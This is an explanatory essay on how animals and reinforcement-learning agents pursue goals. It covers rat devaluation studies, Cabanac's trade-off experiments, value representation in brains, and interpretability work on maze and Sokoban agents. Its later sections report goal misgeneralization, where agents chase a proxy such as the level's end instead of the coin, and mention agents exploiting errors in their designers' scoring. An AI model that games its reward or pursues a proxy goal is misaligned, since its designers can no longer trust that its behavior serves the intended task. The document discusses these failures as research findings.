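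*Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) reviews experiments that complicate this account. Bouton, Eric Thrailkill and others trained rats to press for pellets that were available only while a 30-second tone was on. The rats pressed about 30 to 40 times a minute during the tone and at most 10 times a minute outside it. Devaluing the pellets reduced their pressing after 4, 22 and even 66 sessions. After 66 sessions, the rats had earned more than a thousand pellets, although about 360 can produce a habit when rats press freely in long sessions.

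On this schedule, only half of the tones brought any food. When every tone brought at least one pellet, rats formed a habit, even though the two groups received the same number of pellets. In both groups, pressing produced food only during the tone, so a lost connection between pressing and food does not easily explain the difference. Bouton suggests that animals attend less to what they are doing when the reward is predictable, and that this inattention lets a habit form. But when the signal was a lever that slid into the box, rats formed a habit whether or not every trial brought food, which is an exception to his account.

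Habitual lever pressing can also become goal-directed again. Bouton reports that an unexpected reward or a change of surroundings can restore sensitivity to devaluation. *A Theory of Actions and Habits* (Perez, 2019) presents a quantitative theory that Perez developed with Dickinson. Bouton objects that their model treats habit learning as erasing the capacity for goal-directed control. If that capacity returns when the rat is moved to another box, the rat must have kept what it learned about the outcome. A habitual rat may thus resemble the thermostat that displayed 20 degrees while a metal strip controlled the heating. The rat has information about the pellet, but that information is not guiding the lever press.

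An animal that is insensitive to outcome devaluation has not necessarily formed a habit. In *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, rats were insensitive after 2 and 8 training sessions, sensitive after 16 and insensitive again after 31. The researchers also let the rats choose between the trained lever and an unfamiliar one, which helped to distinguish the early insensitivity from the late. Rats with 16 or 31 sessions preferred the trained lever, whereas rats in the early stage had not yet settled on a particular action. Rats do not always follow this order. In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*, they were already sensitive after one session and quickly lost that sensitivity with further training.

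Habits may save enough effort to outweigh the accuracy they lose. The model in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off* assumes that working out the consequences of an action takes time, so an animal should do it only when it is likely to improve the choice enough to justify the delay. The household robot similarly had to decide how often to review its options. On this model, a cost determines whether the animal consults a goal, which fits McFarland's emphasis on costs but still gives represented outcomes a role.

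### Learning what food is worth in each state

The cost model assumes that a change in hunger immediately changes how strongly food attracts an animal. In the earlier example, eating one unit a minute lowered the cost by 12 a minute when hunger was 6, but would lower it by only 2 a minute when hunger was 1. Experiments on incentive learning found that a rat's lever pressing may not adjust this way.

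In *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues trained hungry rats to press a lever for pellets, then reduced their hunger and tested them without food. This had no detectable effect on pressing unless the rats had previously eaten the pellets when they were not hungry. Balleine had earlier found that rats that learned to press for a new food while full likewise did not press more when hungry until they had tasted that food while hungry.

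A rat has to learn that a pellet is less rewarding on a full stomach before this affects what it will do to get one. A rat that had eaten pellets only at a hunger of 6 would act as if they were still worth 12 when its hunger fell to 1. The simple product rule, which always uses the present deficit to compare options, therefore does not describe how these rats decided to press. The result matters less outside the laboratory, because an animal that has eaten its usual foods at many levels of hunger has already learned what they are worth at each, so its choices may fit the product rule well.

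Incentive learning is also a reason to be careful with negative results. Heyes and Dickinson describe a researcher who makes rats thirsty instead of hungry and expects them to change how hard they work for sugar water. If their behavior doesn't change, she might conclude that they are not acting on a desire for it. She would be wrong, because rats do change their behavior once they have drunk the solution and eaten the food pellets while thirsty. Similarly, Dickinson and colleagues found that highly trained rats could seem indifferent to a loss of hunger, but a final study detected an effect after the rats had more experience of the pellets when they were not hungry.

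### Allen and Bekoff's objections to the laboratory criteria

Allen and Bekoff drew on the philosopher W. V. Quine's point that nobody can test a hypothesis in isolation. If a rat fails a devaluation test, we can keep the claim that it acts on a desire and blame another assumption, such as that the experimenter really changed the desire. Heyes and Dickinson accept this. They never thought that one experiment could settle the matter, and the thirsty rats show how easily a single experiment can mislead. But they think the greater danger is that people will always find a way to save an explanation based on belief and desire.

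Heyes and Dickinson looked for behavior that makes sense in light of a belief and a desire. Allen and Bekoff raised a second objection, that beliefs and desires might also cause behavior in other ways, so an action could fail the test and still be caused by them. Heyes and Dickinson agreed that this was possible, but said that Allen and Bekoff had not offered a way to distinguish behavior caused by a belief from behavior caused by some simpler internal state. That is a strong reply about evidence, though it does not show that the simpler explanation is true.

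Okasha agrees with the critics about the causal criterion. An animal could want food and believe that it is behind a rock without being able to learn which of two levers produces it. He suggests calling behavior goal-directed when it is so flexible and complex that no other explanation is feasible, though he admits that this criterion is vaguer. Under it, *Portia*'s behavior would have counted as goal-directed until somebody thought of explaining it by the rule about horizontal lines.

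The disagreement over natural settings is harder to resolve. Bekoff and Allen fear that a laboratory may remove the combination of cues that an animal normally uses, and they cite the primatologist William McGrew's remark that no experiment has simulated the delicate probing wild chimpanzees use to fish for termites. Heyes and Dickinson answer that natural selection fits animals to their usual surroundings, so behavior there will look rational whether or not the animal reasons. An experimenter can tell which is true only by giving actions unusual consequences. Both worries are justified. Because an artificial setting can make a capable animal fail and a natural one can make a simple mechanism look like a capable mind, a well-controlled success in the laboratory is stronger evidence than a failure there.

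### What an "as if" description can absorb

In response to evidence about animal minds, McFarland argued that it is usually enough to describe an animal *as if* it had beliefs and desires. In *Guilty Robots, Happy Dogs*, he considered dogs that seem to teach their pups. He accepted that the mother behaves as if she wants the pups to act in a certain way, but he did not think this showed that she does want it. The pups may learn because she does certain things in their presence, and natural selection could favor her doing those things even if she never thinks about what the pups know.

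His dog Border's yip and stare tempted McFarland to say more. In the extract on OUPblog, he adds that when she heard a visitor or another dog outside, she came to him instead of trying the door. She used the same signal for water, food and a cuddle, and he worked out what she wanted from the context. But the context could also have triggered the yip. If coming to him had often led to an open door and waiting at the door had not, she could have learned to come to him without any idea of what he would do next.

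The plover's broken-wing display fits the same kind of description, and so does the behavior of scrub jays, which hide food and come back for it later. Okasha reports that a jay may delay hiding food while other birds are watching, or choose a place they can't see. Nicola Clayton, Nathan Emery and Dickinson argue that only beliefs, desires and memories explain the birds' behavior adequately. McFarland could answer that a watching bird raises the cost of hiding food, and that a jay needs only to respond to the watcher.

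The rats' behavior is harder to explain with a cost function. Before the pellets are devalued, a moderately trained rat and a habitual one can press the same lever at the same rate, as if both want pellets. Afterward, both reject the pellets, but only the moderately trained rat presses less. A higher cost of eating pellets describes the change in both rats but doesn't explain why only one presses less. To make that adjustment, the moderately trained rat needs an internal link between pressing and this particular food.

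That link meets much of McFarland's strict standard, because what the rat learned about pellets in one procedure changes what it does in another. The information is therefore not simply part of the routine for pressing. McFarland also requires that something physically identifiable carry the information. Bouton writes in a review that as a habit forms, control passes from the inner part of the dorsal striatum, a brain region, to the outer part. This shows roughly which parts of the brain the two kinds of control depend on, but not which pattern of activity represents a pellet. Still, when a moderately trained rat presses because it expects and wants a pellet, the pellet is its goal in more than a figurative sense.

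McFarland could have given Border a similar test. Suppose she learned to touch his hand for cheese and ring a bell for biscuits. He could let her eat all the cheese she wanted, then offer her the hand and the bell without giving her any food. If she rang the bell as usual but seldom touched his hand, she would be using what she knew about the result of each request. If she kept touching his hand, he would still need to check whether she had formed a habit. One dog would be enough to start with, because he could repeat the test with biscuits and compare her with herself, as the experimenters did with each mouse. Bekoff often used his own dog, Jethro, to make general points about play. He and Allen recall that most people thought arguments from Jethro alone would be weak, but reconsidered when Bekoff asked about research on other single animals.

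## Whether animals represent costs and values

In the model-free account, a habitual rat keeps pressing a lever for pellets it no longer wants because its brain stores a high value for pressing. If that account is right, the rat represents how good an option is without representing what the option is for. An animal that chooses by cost might likewise have signals that represent its costs, or natural selection might have tuned it to behave as if it had them.

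### The hedonic model and the automaton model

In *Guilty Robots, Happy Dogs*, McFarland described two models of how an animal compromises between competing needs. For example, a bird may have to leave a sheltered hedge to feed in a cold wind. In the hedonic model, the cold feels unpleasant and the food pleasant, and the bird combines these feelings and acts to get the most pleasure and the least displeasure. In the automaton model, the bird adjusts its behavior automatically and reaches a good compromise because of how it is tuned. The bird might stay out for exactly four minutes under either model.

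According to McFarland, the fundamental difference is that the maximized quantity is explicit in the hedonic model and implicit in the automaton model. The cart that follows *u* = 5 − 0.5*x* is an automaton in this sense because it minimizes a cost without explicitly representing it.

This pair of models leaves out the possibility that a bird's brain could carry an explicit signal for the value of each option, and use those signals to choose, without the bird feeling pleasure or anything else. Whether an animal represents value is a separate question from whether it feels value, and different evidence bears on each.

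### Cabanac's trade-offs

The physiologist Michel Cabanac spent much of the 1980s and 1990s making people and animals trade one kind of comfort against another. In *Money versus pain*, Cabanac (1986) paid ten healthy men to sit against a wall without a seat, which soon makes the thighs hurt. Each man did six sessions, one for a lump sum and the others for 0.2, 0.5, 1.25, 3.125 or 7.8125 French francs per 20 seconds held. Pain began after 15 seconds on average, and the men's ratings of it then rose linearly with time.

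The time participants held out increased with the logarithm of the pay rate. Each rate was two and a half times the previous one, so each increase added about the same amount of time. The smallest increase raised the rate by 0.3 francs per 20 seconds, and the largest raised it by nearly 4.7. Cabanac concluded that the utility of money decreased when set against pain.

Suppose a man stands up when the cost of the next few seconds of pain exceeds the value of the pay. The stopping times would then fit Cabanac's conclusion, but they would fit equally well if every franc kept its full value and the cost of the pain grew exponentially. The men rated their pain as rising steadily, which favors Cabanac's reading, but rats can't provide such ratings.

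In other experiments, people paid for sandwiches that they found more or less tasty. Cabanac (1992) proposed that people and animals use pleasure as a common currency to rank their needs, and make every trade-off by maximizing it. He took the idea that a common currency is needed from a 1975 paper by McFarland and Sibly.

McFarland did not think these experiments settled the matter, even though the subjects could describe their decisions. He doubted that a trade-off involving money has to have a conscious part, because a subliminal process can apparently replace a conscious motive. Signals from a man's tired thighs might make him both stand up and report pain, without the pain causing him to stand. Brown and Birch (2025), in *When and why are motivational trade-offs evidence of sentience?*, acknowledge that researchers still lack reliable methods for separating conscious from unconscious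 states of this kind.

In Cabanac's work, rats that had to cross a cold tunnel to reach food ate fewer, larger meals, much like the mink behind heavy doors. In a later experiment, which Brown and Birch also describe, Balasko and Cabanac varied the temperature of a tunnel and the sweetness of the drink at its end. Thirsty rats drank a little more with each increase in warmth or sweetness. The results were regular enough to predict how much a rat would drink at an untested combination of temperature and sweetness. Cabanac and his colleagues inferred that the rats were weighing how bad the cold felt against how good the drink tasted.

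In animals, Cabanac measured pleasure by their choices. If whatever a rat chooses counts as the most pleasant option, no choice could show that rats do anything other than maximize pleasure. A smooth trade-off is also weak evidence of pleasure, because a very simple nervous system can produce one. The nematode *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm with 302 neurons, will cross a harmful barrier of copper or fructose to reach an odor that usually signals food. It is more likely to cross if the odor is stronger, the barrier is weaker, or it hasn't eaten for a few hours. In some cases three neurons are enough for the decision. Two detect the competing stimuli, and a third adds up their signals with different weights. Brown and Birch do not rule out that the worm feels something, but this circuit does not require feeling to work.

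### Spurrett's case for represented values

In *The Descent of Preferences* (2018), the philosopher David Spurrett uses "preference" to mean a brain state that represents the expected value of an action or situation. The animal need not be conscious of this state or use it in deliberation. In the vocabulary of cost models, such a preference is a quasi-utility that the animal actually represents.

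His argument starts from the many things an animal has to take into account. A zebra that walks to the water hole uses energy and time and may encounter lions, but it may also find water, fresh grass or a mate. How much each of these matters depends on the zebra's condition. To choose efficiently, the zebra has to respond to all of this at once. If its brain attaches a value to each available action, and keeps those values in line with its needs and opportunities, it can favor the action with the highest value.

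The philosopher Kim Sterelny thought that most animals could manage without representing costs and values. He expected internal signals to be reliable enough for a fairly fixed hierarchy of drives to control behavior, because the parts of a body have common interests. Spurrett replies that even honest signals can be hard to interpret. For example, artificial sweeteners set off receptors whose function is to respond to digestible sugar. Cold receptors outnumber warm ones by about eight to one on the human nose and four to one on the cheeks, while the lips have almost no cold receptors. A single signal for "too cold" has to combine input from all these areas.

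An animal also couldn't use a concrete quantity such as calories to compare everything, so the scale has to be more abstract than any of the things it compares. Calories matter most to a starving animal and hardly at all to one dying of thirst. Spurrett borrows an example from McFarland and Bösser, in which shoppers who aren't poor are more likely to run short of time than of money when buying groceries.

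None of this requires the animal to represent a goal. The value of walking to the water hole can rise as a zebra loses water even if nothing in the zebra represents the state of having drunk. Spurrett accepts that animals have goals in the sense that their behavior serves survival and reproduction, but thinks they generally don't represent these goals.

### Rules that do without values

Spurrett claims only that values *could* make choice efficient, and there are other ways to choose. The sea slug *Pleurobranchaea* eats almost any animal matter it meets, including the eggs of other sea slugs. A hormone it releases while laying its own eggs keeps it from eating them by stopping its mouth from moving, not by giving them a low value as food. Parasitoid wasps, which lay their eggs in caterpillars or aphids, have to decide when to leave one patch of hosts for another. Brown and Birch report that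 in some species the chance of leaving depends simply on how many hosts the wasp has met there.

A rule of this kind can do extremely well in the conditions it suits. The bird with a hunger of 6 and a thirst of 5 needed eleven minutes to eat and drink its fill, and it kept its total cost to 222 by continuously comparing *hr* with *ws*. A bird that eats and drinks in alternate minutes, comparing nothing, would have a total of 223.7. But if both birds start with a hunger of 1 and a thirst of 10 after a hot morning, the comparing bird drinks for nine minutes before eating any seeds, and its total over eleven minutes is 343. The other bird keeps returning to the seeds long after its hunger has gone, so its total is 647 and it ends with a thirst of 5.

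Spurrett describes a similar weakness in fixed priorities, which can make an animal pass up a larger benefit for a smaller one. A bird that always puts water before food will relieve a thirst of 1 before a hunger of 6, although eating would lower its cost six times as fast. Values also reduce the number of rules an animal needs. A bird with ten foods and a separate rule for each pair would need 45 rules, and an eleventh food would add ten more. If the bird instead gave each food a value, the eleventh food would add only one value.

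These comparisons support the final version of Spurrett's claim, that selection will favor preferences when the gains outweigh the costs of producing and using them, provided they can evolve from the existing design. An airbag triggered by a crash sensor has only one use, so it would gain nothing from preferences. An animal may combine the two methods, using a simple trigger to switch from feeding to flight and a set of values to choose among foods.

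The rule of comparing *hr* with *ws* is harder to classify. If a hunger signal in the bird's brain amplifies its response to seeds, and the amplified signal competes with a similar one for water, then the amplified signal carries information about how fast eating would lower the bird's cost, and the competition uses that information. Spurrett would probably count this as a preference, which would make McFarland's cost-comparing animal an example of Spurrett's account. McFarland might object that the signal is only part of a procedure, as he would say of someone's practical knowledge of how to tie a knot. The objection is stronger for the nematode, whose summed signal does little more than move it forward or turn it around, than for an animal that uses the same value in several decisions.

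### A common currency in the brain

"Common currency" can refer to two different things. Spurrett (2014), in *Philosophers should be interested in 'common currency' claims*, calls a currency "ultimate" if it describes a pattern in an animal's choices and "proximal" if the mechanism that makes the choices uses it. McFarland's real cost function is an ultimate currency because it scores behavior by its effect on survival and reproduction. A chess program has a proximal currency if it assigns a number to each possible position and uses those numbers to pick a move.

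Experiments on rats seem to show that they represent the values of different options on a single scale. Shizgal and Conover (1996), in *On the neural computation of utility*, argue that a rat uses common neural circuitry to evaluate a pleasant taste and electrical stimulation of its brain. Rats will work for such stimulation, and in some cases it never satisfies them as food does. The stimulation doesn't make the rat perceive food, so it seems to supply value without an object that is valued. When Shizgal and Conover offered stimulation and sugar solution together, rats treated the combination as worth roughly the sum of its parts. They concluded that orderly choice is possible only if the brain represents all the options on a single scale. That conclusion is too strong, because orderly choices could have other causes, but a single scale would naturally explain why the values add.

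More direct evidence comes from monkeys. Michael Platt and Paul Glimcher trained monkeys to choose between two targets by looking at one of them, and rewarded them with juice. While each monkey waited to choose, they recorded from neurons in the circuits that control eye movements. Activity for each movement varied with the juice the monkey could expect from making it. A later study by Klein, Deaner and Platt found that such neurons reflected the value of social rewards as well as drinks. According to a survey that Spurrett cites, activity in the human ventral striatum, a brain region, is associated with the value of money, food, consumer goods and social reputation.

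The monkey results come close to McFarland's standard for explicit representation. The neurons that carry the information are physically identifiable, and the circuit that selects the movement appears to use it. Still, a neuron might be more active before a highly rewarded movement because the monkey is attending more to that target. The evidence would be stronger if artificially changing the activity changed the monkey's choices to match.

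Brown and Birch question a different part of the common-currency idea, Cabanac's claim that feelings provide the scale. Pain tends to seize attention. It interferes with tasks as simple as telling high tones from low ones, and it makes people take more risks and overvalue immediate relief. If pain served to weigh an injury against other concerns, we might instead expect people in pain to weigh their options well. Brown and Birch add that feelings might still be compared on one scale, but with distorted weights, or that strong feelings might drive fast decisions without careful weighing.

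One possible test of whether an animal gives costs and rewards fixed weights is to look for changes in the rate at which it exchanges one good for another. In an experiment by Gibbons and colleagues, bumblebees chose between a feeder at room temperature and a hot one with sweeter sugar water. Most accepted the heat when the difference in sweetness was large. They had to decide before landing, so they must have relied on what they had learned. In a follow-up with ten bees, the pattern persisted when the feeders were empty. If present pain has more influence than remembered pain, a bee standing on the hot surface should need more sugar to accept the heat than one choosing from memory. Such a difference would be evidence against the bee giving heat a single fixed weight, but not against value signals in its brain.

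Spurrett doubts that animals have one accurate, central list of values. Nerve cells usually signal how a quantity compares with a changing baseline, which makes good use of their limited range but loses information about absolute size. Suppose the brain divides each option's value by the total for all options in view. Options worth 6 and 5 then produce signals of 0.55 and 0.45. Adding a third option worth 3 lowers these signals to 0.43 and 0.36. The smaller gap between them means that random noise in the brain will more often make the animal pick the worse of the original two, although neither option's value has changed.

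He also expects brains to save effort by choosing first between broad categories, such as foraging and resting, and by keeping several simplified copies of the same values. These copies can conflict, so an addict who has given up a drug may still turn to look at things associated with it. So there is good evidence that some brains represent the values of some options, but much weaker evidence that animals make every choice by comparing options on a single scale.

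### Goals and values in four combinations

Some researchers think that the brain computes values from goals. In *Where does value come from?*, Juechems and Summerfield note that nature does not score an animal's actions the way a video game scores a player's. A drink provides a taste and some water, and the animal has to work out what these are worth. They propose that the brain stores desired states, or set points, and values an action by how much closer it brings the animal to them. In people, the set points would include aims such as financial security. This proposal adds to McFarland's state space the claim that the brain itself stores the origin.

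The claim that an animal also stores a set point is hard to test with a thirsty monkey working for water. While the monkey is well short of its set point, the reduction in distance matches the amount of water it receives, so explanations based on distance and on amount make the same predictions. The predictions differ only as the monkey approaches the set point, and by then the experimenter has usually ended the session. Even if the session continued, a drop in the value of water wouldn't prove that the monkey stores a set point, since a thirst signal that fades as the monkey drinks would have the same effect.

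A system can therefore represent goals, values, both or neither.

| | Represents values | Does not represent values |
|---|---|---|
| **Represents a goal** | A moderately trained rat that works out what pressing is worth from the pellet it expects | A digital thermostat that compares the room with a stored temperature |
| **Does not represent a goal** | A habitual rat with a stored value for pressing | A parasitoid wasp that leaves a patch by a fixed rule |

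The thermostat turns the heating on or off without rating the two options. An animal that fits McFarland's automaton model belongs with the wasp, and a zebra with nothing more than Spurrett's preferences belongs with the habitual rat. The rat's classification is less certain, because the sight of the lever may trigger pressing directly, with no value attached, in which case the rat belongs with the wasp too.

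## Agents trained by reward

Some artificial agents, like the habitual rat with its stored value for pressing, act on stored values. The simplest keep them in tables of numbers that anyone can read. Others are large neural networks whose contents nobody wrote, so researchers have to infer how they work, as ethologists do with animals. But the researchers can record every artificial neuron and change any of them while the agent is acting.

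### Reward, return and value

At each step, a reinforcement learning agent receives a description of its situation, called the state, and takes an action. It then receives the next state and a reward, a single number that can be negative. The return is the total reward from that point on, usually discounted by a factor γ for each step of delay. A value function gives the return the agent can expect from a state, or from taking a particular action in it. The policy is the agent's mapping from states to actions.

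An agent called DQN learned to play Atari video games about as well as people do. As the philosopher Patrick Butlin (2022) explains in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, it received the pixels on the screen as its state and changes in the score as its reward. A good move may not affect the score until much later, so the agent needs a way to pass credit back to earlier actions. DQN used Q-learning, which estimates a value *Q*(*s*, *a*) for taking action *a* in state *s* and updates it after each step:

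*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α[*R* + γ*Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)].

Here *R* is the reward, *s*′ is the next state, *a*′ is the action with the highest estimated value in that state, and α sets the size of the update. The rule for the model-free rat was the same, but without the term for the next state.

Suppose a cleaning robot's state is the room it is in. In the hallway it can sweep, which earns 2 and ends the episode, or drive to the kitchen, which earns nothing. Sweeping the kitchen then earns 10 and ends the episode. All the values start at 0, α is 0.5 and γ is 0.9. While exploring, the robot goes to the kitchen and sweeps it in each of three episodes.

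| After trip | Value of driving to the kitchen | Value of sweeping the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 8.75 |

On the first trip, driving to the kitchen earns no reward and leads to a room where every action is still worth 0, so the value of driving there doesn't change. On the second trip, sweeping the kitchen is already worth 5, so the value of driving there rises by 0.5 × 0.9 × 5 = 2.25. Sweeping the hallway can never be worth more than 2, so a robot that takes the highest-valued action will now drive to the kitchen instead of collecting the immediate reward in the hallway.

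The robot's memory contains only numbers attached to actions, with no description of a clean kitchen, although its behavior looks purposeful. If the owner swept the kitchen first, the robot would still drive there and would stop only after enough unrewarded trips had lowered those numbers.

### How far the parallel with McFarland goes

The reward function used in training corresponds to McFarland's real cost function, with the sign reversed. It scores what the agent does, whether or not the agent contains anything like it. The function that fits the trained agent's behavior corresponds to the goal function. The policy may contain neither function. Juechems and Summerfield observe that in reinforcement learning, goals are a by-product of policies that optimize reward rather than something the agent computes with, a view similar to McFarland's view of animals.

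The two functions can also differ, as they did for the bird that gave thirst half its proper weight. If a family that never cooks buys the trained cleaning robot, the robot will keep driving to their spotless kitchen. Its behavior fits a function that favors kitchens, which suited the house it trained in. As with animals, many other functions would fit the same behavior.

An artificial agent's rewards differ from an animal's real costs in that a person designs them. In Juechems and Summerfield's example, a researcher training a self-driving car might reward it for reaching its destination quickly and penalize it for breaking traffic laws. The researcher can make a mistake, such as forgetting to penalize tailgating. Nobody designed the real cost of thirst, so it can't be mistaken in this way. A real cost also applies throughout an animal's life, whereas many artificial agents receive no reward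 after training.

The other difference is that many of these agents contain a value network, which explicitly estimates the return. The estimate therefore has an identifiable bearer, but what uses it depends on the design. DQN chooses its actions by comparing values, so the agent itself uses them. In other designs, a training algorithm uses the value network to adjust a separate policy. The finished policy acts without the value network, so an engineer could delete it after training without changing the agent's behavior.

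### The blue-minimizing robot

Scott Alexander's 2011 essay *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* describes a machine that rolls forward, sweeps its camera across the scene, and fires a laser at anything that registers as blue enough. Alexander concludes that the robot is "a behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer", although an onlooker would say that it exists to destroy blue objects. If a gray projector casts a blue hologram, the robot fires at the hologram every time and leaves the projector alone. With a color-inverting lens on its camera, it starts shooting yellow things and does nothing about the lens. If the government built it to fight terrorists in blue uniforms, that was the government's goal rather than the robot's.

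Alexander gives the robot a side module with human-level intelligence, which learns exactly how holograms work. The robot still shoots at the hologram because the module doesn't control the laser. The module might well represent the goal of removing blue from the world, but on McFarland's definition this wouldn't make the robot goal-directed, since the representation doesn't guide the robot's behavior.

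Wei Dai replied in a comment that another robot could behave in the same way while modeling the world as a grid of colored cells, predicting what each shot would do, and assigning negative utility to blue cells. An engineer could easily make either robot shoot at green things instead by changing the color in the first robot's firing rule or the second robot's utility function. The stored color triggers a shot in the first robot, while in the second it helps specify which future the robot should bring about.

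### Whether trained agents aim at reward

Alexander's robot runs a program that somebody wrote. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) made a related argument about trained agents, that reward shapes an agent's policy but generally does not become what the agent pursues.

Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. Each press makes the robot more likely to act the same way in similar situations. Since the robot was responding to trash at the time, training strengthens its responses to trash. The robot may later work out that the button causes these changes, but that alone gives it no motive to press the button. If its goal has become putting trash away, it has a reason not to press it, because doing so would train it to press buttons and neglect trash.

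Turner argues that training need not produce agents that want reward, even though it selects agents that earn a lot of it, just as natural selection favored animals that passed on their genes without producing animals that aim to do so. Training also favors whatever reliably accompanies reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal that is also the only red object around, training favors reaching red objects just as strongly as it favors earning reward.

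Some learning methods are proven to eventually find the policy with the highest return. One, value iteration, spreads the value of a rewarding state back to every state from which the agent could reach it. If a drug on the other side of the world were rewarding enough, such an agent would travel there to take it. Turner argues that the conditions for these proofs do not hold in the real world, where an agent that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself.

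Turner accepts that some agents will aim at reward. If someone thinks about how rewarding a pizza will be just before eating it, the reward from eating strengthens that thought along with the others, and he believes many people value reward to some extent. In 2023 he added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly based on the rewards its actions earned.

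Turner's claim differs from McFarland's. Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward, even if it has no explicit representation of reward. This is a claim about the goal function, so we could test it by offering the agent that choice. Turner gives good reasons not to assume that the goal function matches the reward, but he says he holds his own account of what training usually produces only weakly. An agent that exploits a mistake in how its designers score it doesn't refute him, because it may have learned the exploit as another rewarded routine.

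*Two notions of a goal* discusses Turner's claim by distinguishing target states from success metrics. After training ends, an agent still chooses actions but no longer learns. People keep learning from feedback while they act, which may be why we so easily confuse what shaped our behavior with what we are trying to achieve.

### Butlin on functions and goals

Butlin asks why it seems natural to call DQN an agent but not AlexNet, a network that sorts images into 1,000 categories. He starts from the philosopher Fred Dretske's view that an action is something a system has learned to do in response to an internal state, partly because that state is correlated with something in its environment. A bird that learns to peck at red pellets meets this condition, but so does AlexNet, which learns to answer "panda" when it is in an internal state correlated with pictures of pandas.

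Butlin distinguishes AlexNet from DQN by how they learn. During training, AlexNet receives the correct answer for each image, and its outputs don't affect which image comes next. DQN receives only a reward, and its actions affect its later inputs. DQN can therefore learn to take an action because of what that action makes possible later, as the cleaning robot learned to drive to the kitchen. Butlin counts a system as an agent if its outputs come from a learning process sensitive to this kind of usefulness.

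He also separates functions from goals. A feature's function is whatever it does that caused selection or learning to preserve it. Goals belong to whole systems whose learning takes account of how their actions contribute to reward over a period of interaction. A heart therefore has a function but no goals. He says his account does not cover what it is to have a goal in mind, or goal-directed rather than habitual action.

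The cleaning robot therefore has a goal in Butlin's sense but not in McFarland's. The digital thermostat has a goal in McFarland's sense because it uses a represented goal, the stored temperature, but Butlin wouldn't count it as an agent because it has never learned anything.

In another of Butlin's cases, engineers record what DQN does in every state and train a second network to copy it by giving it the correct action each time. The copy would play just as well, but Butlin denies that it is an agent, because its training did not depend on the results of its actions. McFarland would want to look inside both networks, and if the same representation guided both, he would have to classify them together. Butlin and Turner can both be right about DQN. It acts as it does because those actions led to reward, but it doesn't follow that it is aiming at reward.

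### Coins, cheese and the top-right corner

Failures can reveal what an agent has learned to pursue. Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained agents to play CoinRun, a platform game, with the coin always at the far right end of the level. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agents often ran past it to the end. The agents could still run and jump skillfully, but they were pursuing the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues called this failure goal misgeneralization. Getting the coin and reaching the end had always gone together in training, so the agents were rewarded the same way for pursuing either one.

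They found the same failure in a network that solved mazes. In training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes to the top-right corner. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined about 5,000 mazes in which the network had to choose between the two. Using three distances, such as that from the decision point to the cheese, they predicted with 82.4 percent accuracy whether the network would reach the cheese. Always guessing that it would was right 71.4 percent of the time. Straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after they accounted for the number of steps, which suggests that seeing the cheese nearby triggered the pursuit.

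Mini and colleagues found 128 channels about halfway through the network, each a 16 by 16 grid of activations that roughly corresponds to a map of the maze. Eleven of the channels were active where the cheese was. They replaced the activations in these channels with ones from another maze. This changed the network's most likely move at the decision point in 40 percent of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11 percent when it was in the same place.

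The researchers could also redirect the network by setting one of its 32,768 activations at that stage to a large positive value. The network then often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. This worked less well for squares far from the route to the top-right corner. Editing all eleven channels worked slightly better than editing one, and moving the cheese worked better still, so the network must have had other ways of tracking the cheese's location.

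These identifiable channels carry information that the rest of the network uses to choose its moves, but the information is about where the cheese is now. The network computes it afresh from each picture of the maze, much as a heat-seeking missile keeps detecting its target's heat without representing the collision. The edit may therefore work like a false sighting of cheese. *The syntax and semantics of goals* recommends separating the form of a goal representation from its meaning. Here we know the form quite well, but it is less clear that the channels mean "go here" rather than "cheese here". Mini and colleagues did not identify a circuit for the corner, and the tendency to go there may be part of the procedure, like the 5 in the cart's rule.

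### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull a box, so a careless push can make the level impossible to finish. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied an agent that had learned to play on an 8-by-8 grid with four boxes. Its designers gave it no model of the game and no planning program. Its memory had three layers, each holding 32 numbers for every square, and the agent updated each layer three times before every move.

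They counted an agent as planning if it forms possible sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. They guessed that, for each square, this agent would keep track of the direction from which it would next step onto the square and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Either value could also be "never".

They trained linear probes to find out whether the memory held this information. For each possible answer, a probe multiplies a square's 32 numbers by fixed weights and adds up the results to get a score. The probes predicted the agent's later moves far better than similar probes that were given only the board. Including the neighboring squares barely helped, so the agent stored its information about each square at that square.

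Bush and colleagues then watched the plans develop as chains of predicted pushes, which grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets until they met. In one level, the agent first planned to push a box down a short corridor, which would have cut the agent off from another box, but it switched to a longer route within a few updates. In another, it planned to push two boxes to the same target and then found a different target for one of them. When they made the agent stand still for five steps before moving, its plans became more accurate.

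The researchers also edited the plans, because predicting future moves doesn't prove that a plan causes them. They built levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally took the short one. In the agent's memory, they added the pattern for "never" to squares on the short route and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. For comparison, they made edits of the same size with random patterns. The table shows how often the agent solved the level by the long route.

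| Layer edited | Agent's own route | Same, random edit | Box's route | Same, random edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random edits varied greatly in their success, but the edits based on the probes were clearly better in every layer. The plans also appeared during training at about the time the agent began to solve more levels when given extra computing time. Bush and colleagues mainly studied one agent in one game, and they leave open whether agents in general learn to plan.

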